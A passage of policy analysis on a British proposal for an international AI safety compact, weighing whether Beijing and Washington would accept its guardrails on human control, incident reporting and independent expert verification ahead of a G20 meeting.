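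Beijing could accept most of Burnham's outline without changing anything. The first guardrail is close to Xi's formula on human control, the second resembles the incident channel, and China has long said that AI should be for good. The outline doesn't limit the pace of development or set a threshold at which a laboratory must stop. If negotiators turned Burnham's warning about self-improvement into a ban on AI that builds its successors without people, the compact would come much closer to a slowdown. Gao Wen's exception for systems able to change their own objectives suggests that even a sceptic in Beijing might accept part of such a ban.

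The guardrail on independent experts matters most for verification. Britain has not said who would choose the experts or whether they could examine a model during training as well as before release. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. The institute has already tested Chinese models, but it did so from London after they were published, which is very different from entering a laboratory in Hangzhou.

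Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both and works by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it until it imposed no new obligations. Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing, given Trump's dislike of global rules. If the final text let each government appoint its own experts, China could sign it, as it did the Bletchley Declaration, without admitting foreign inspectors.
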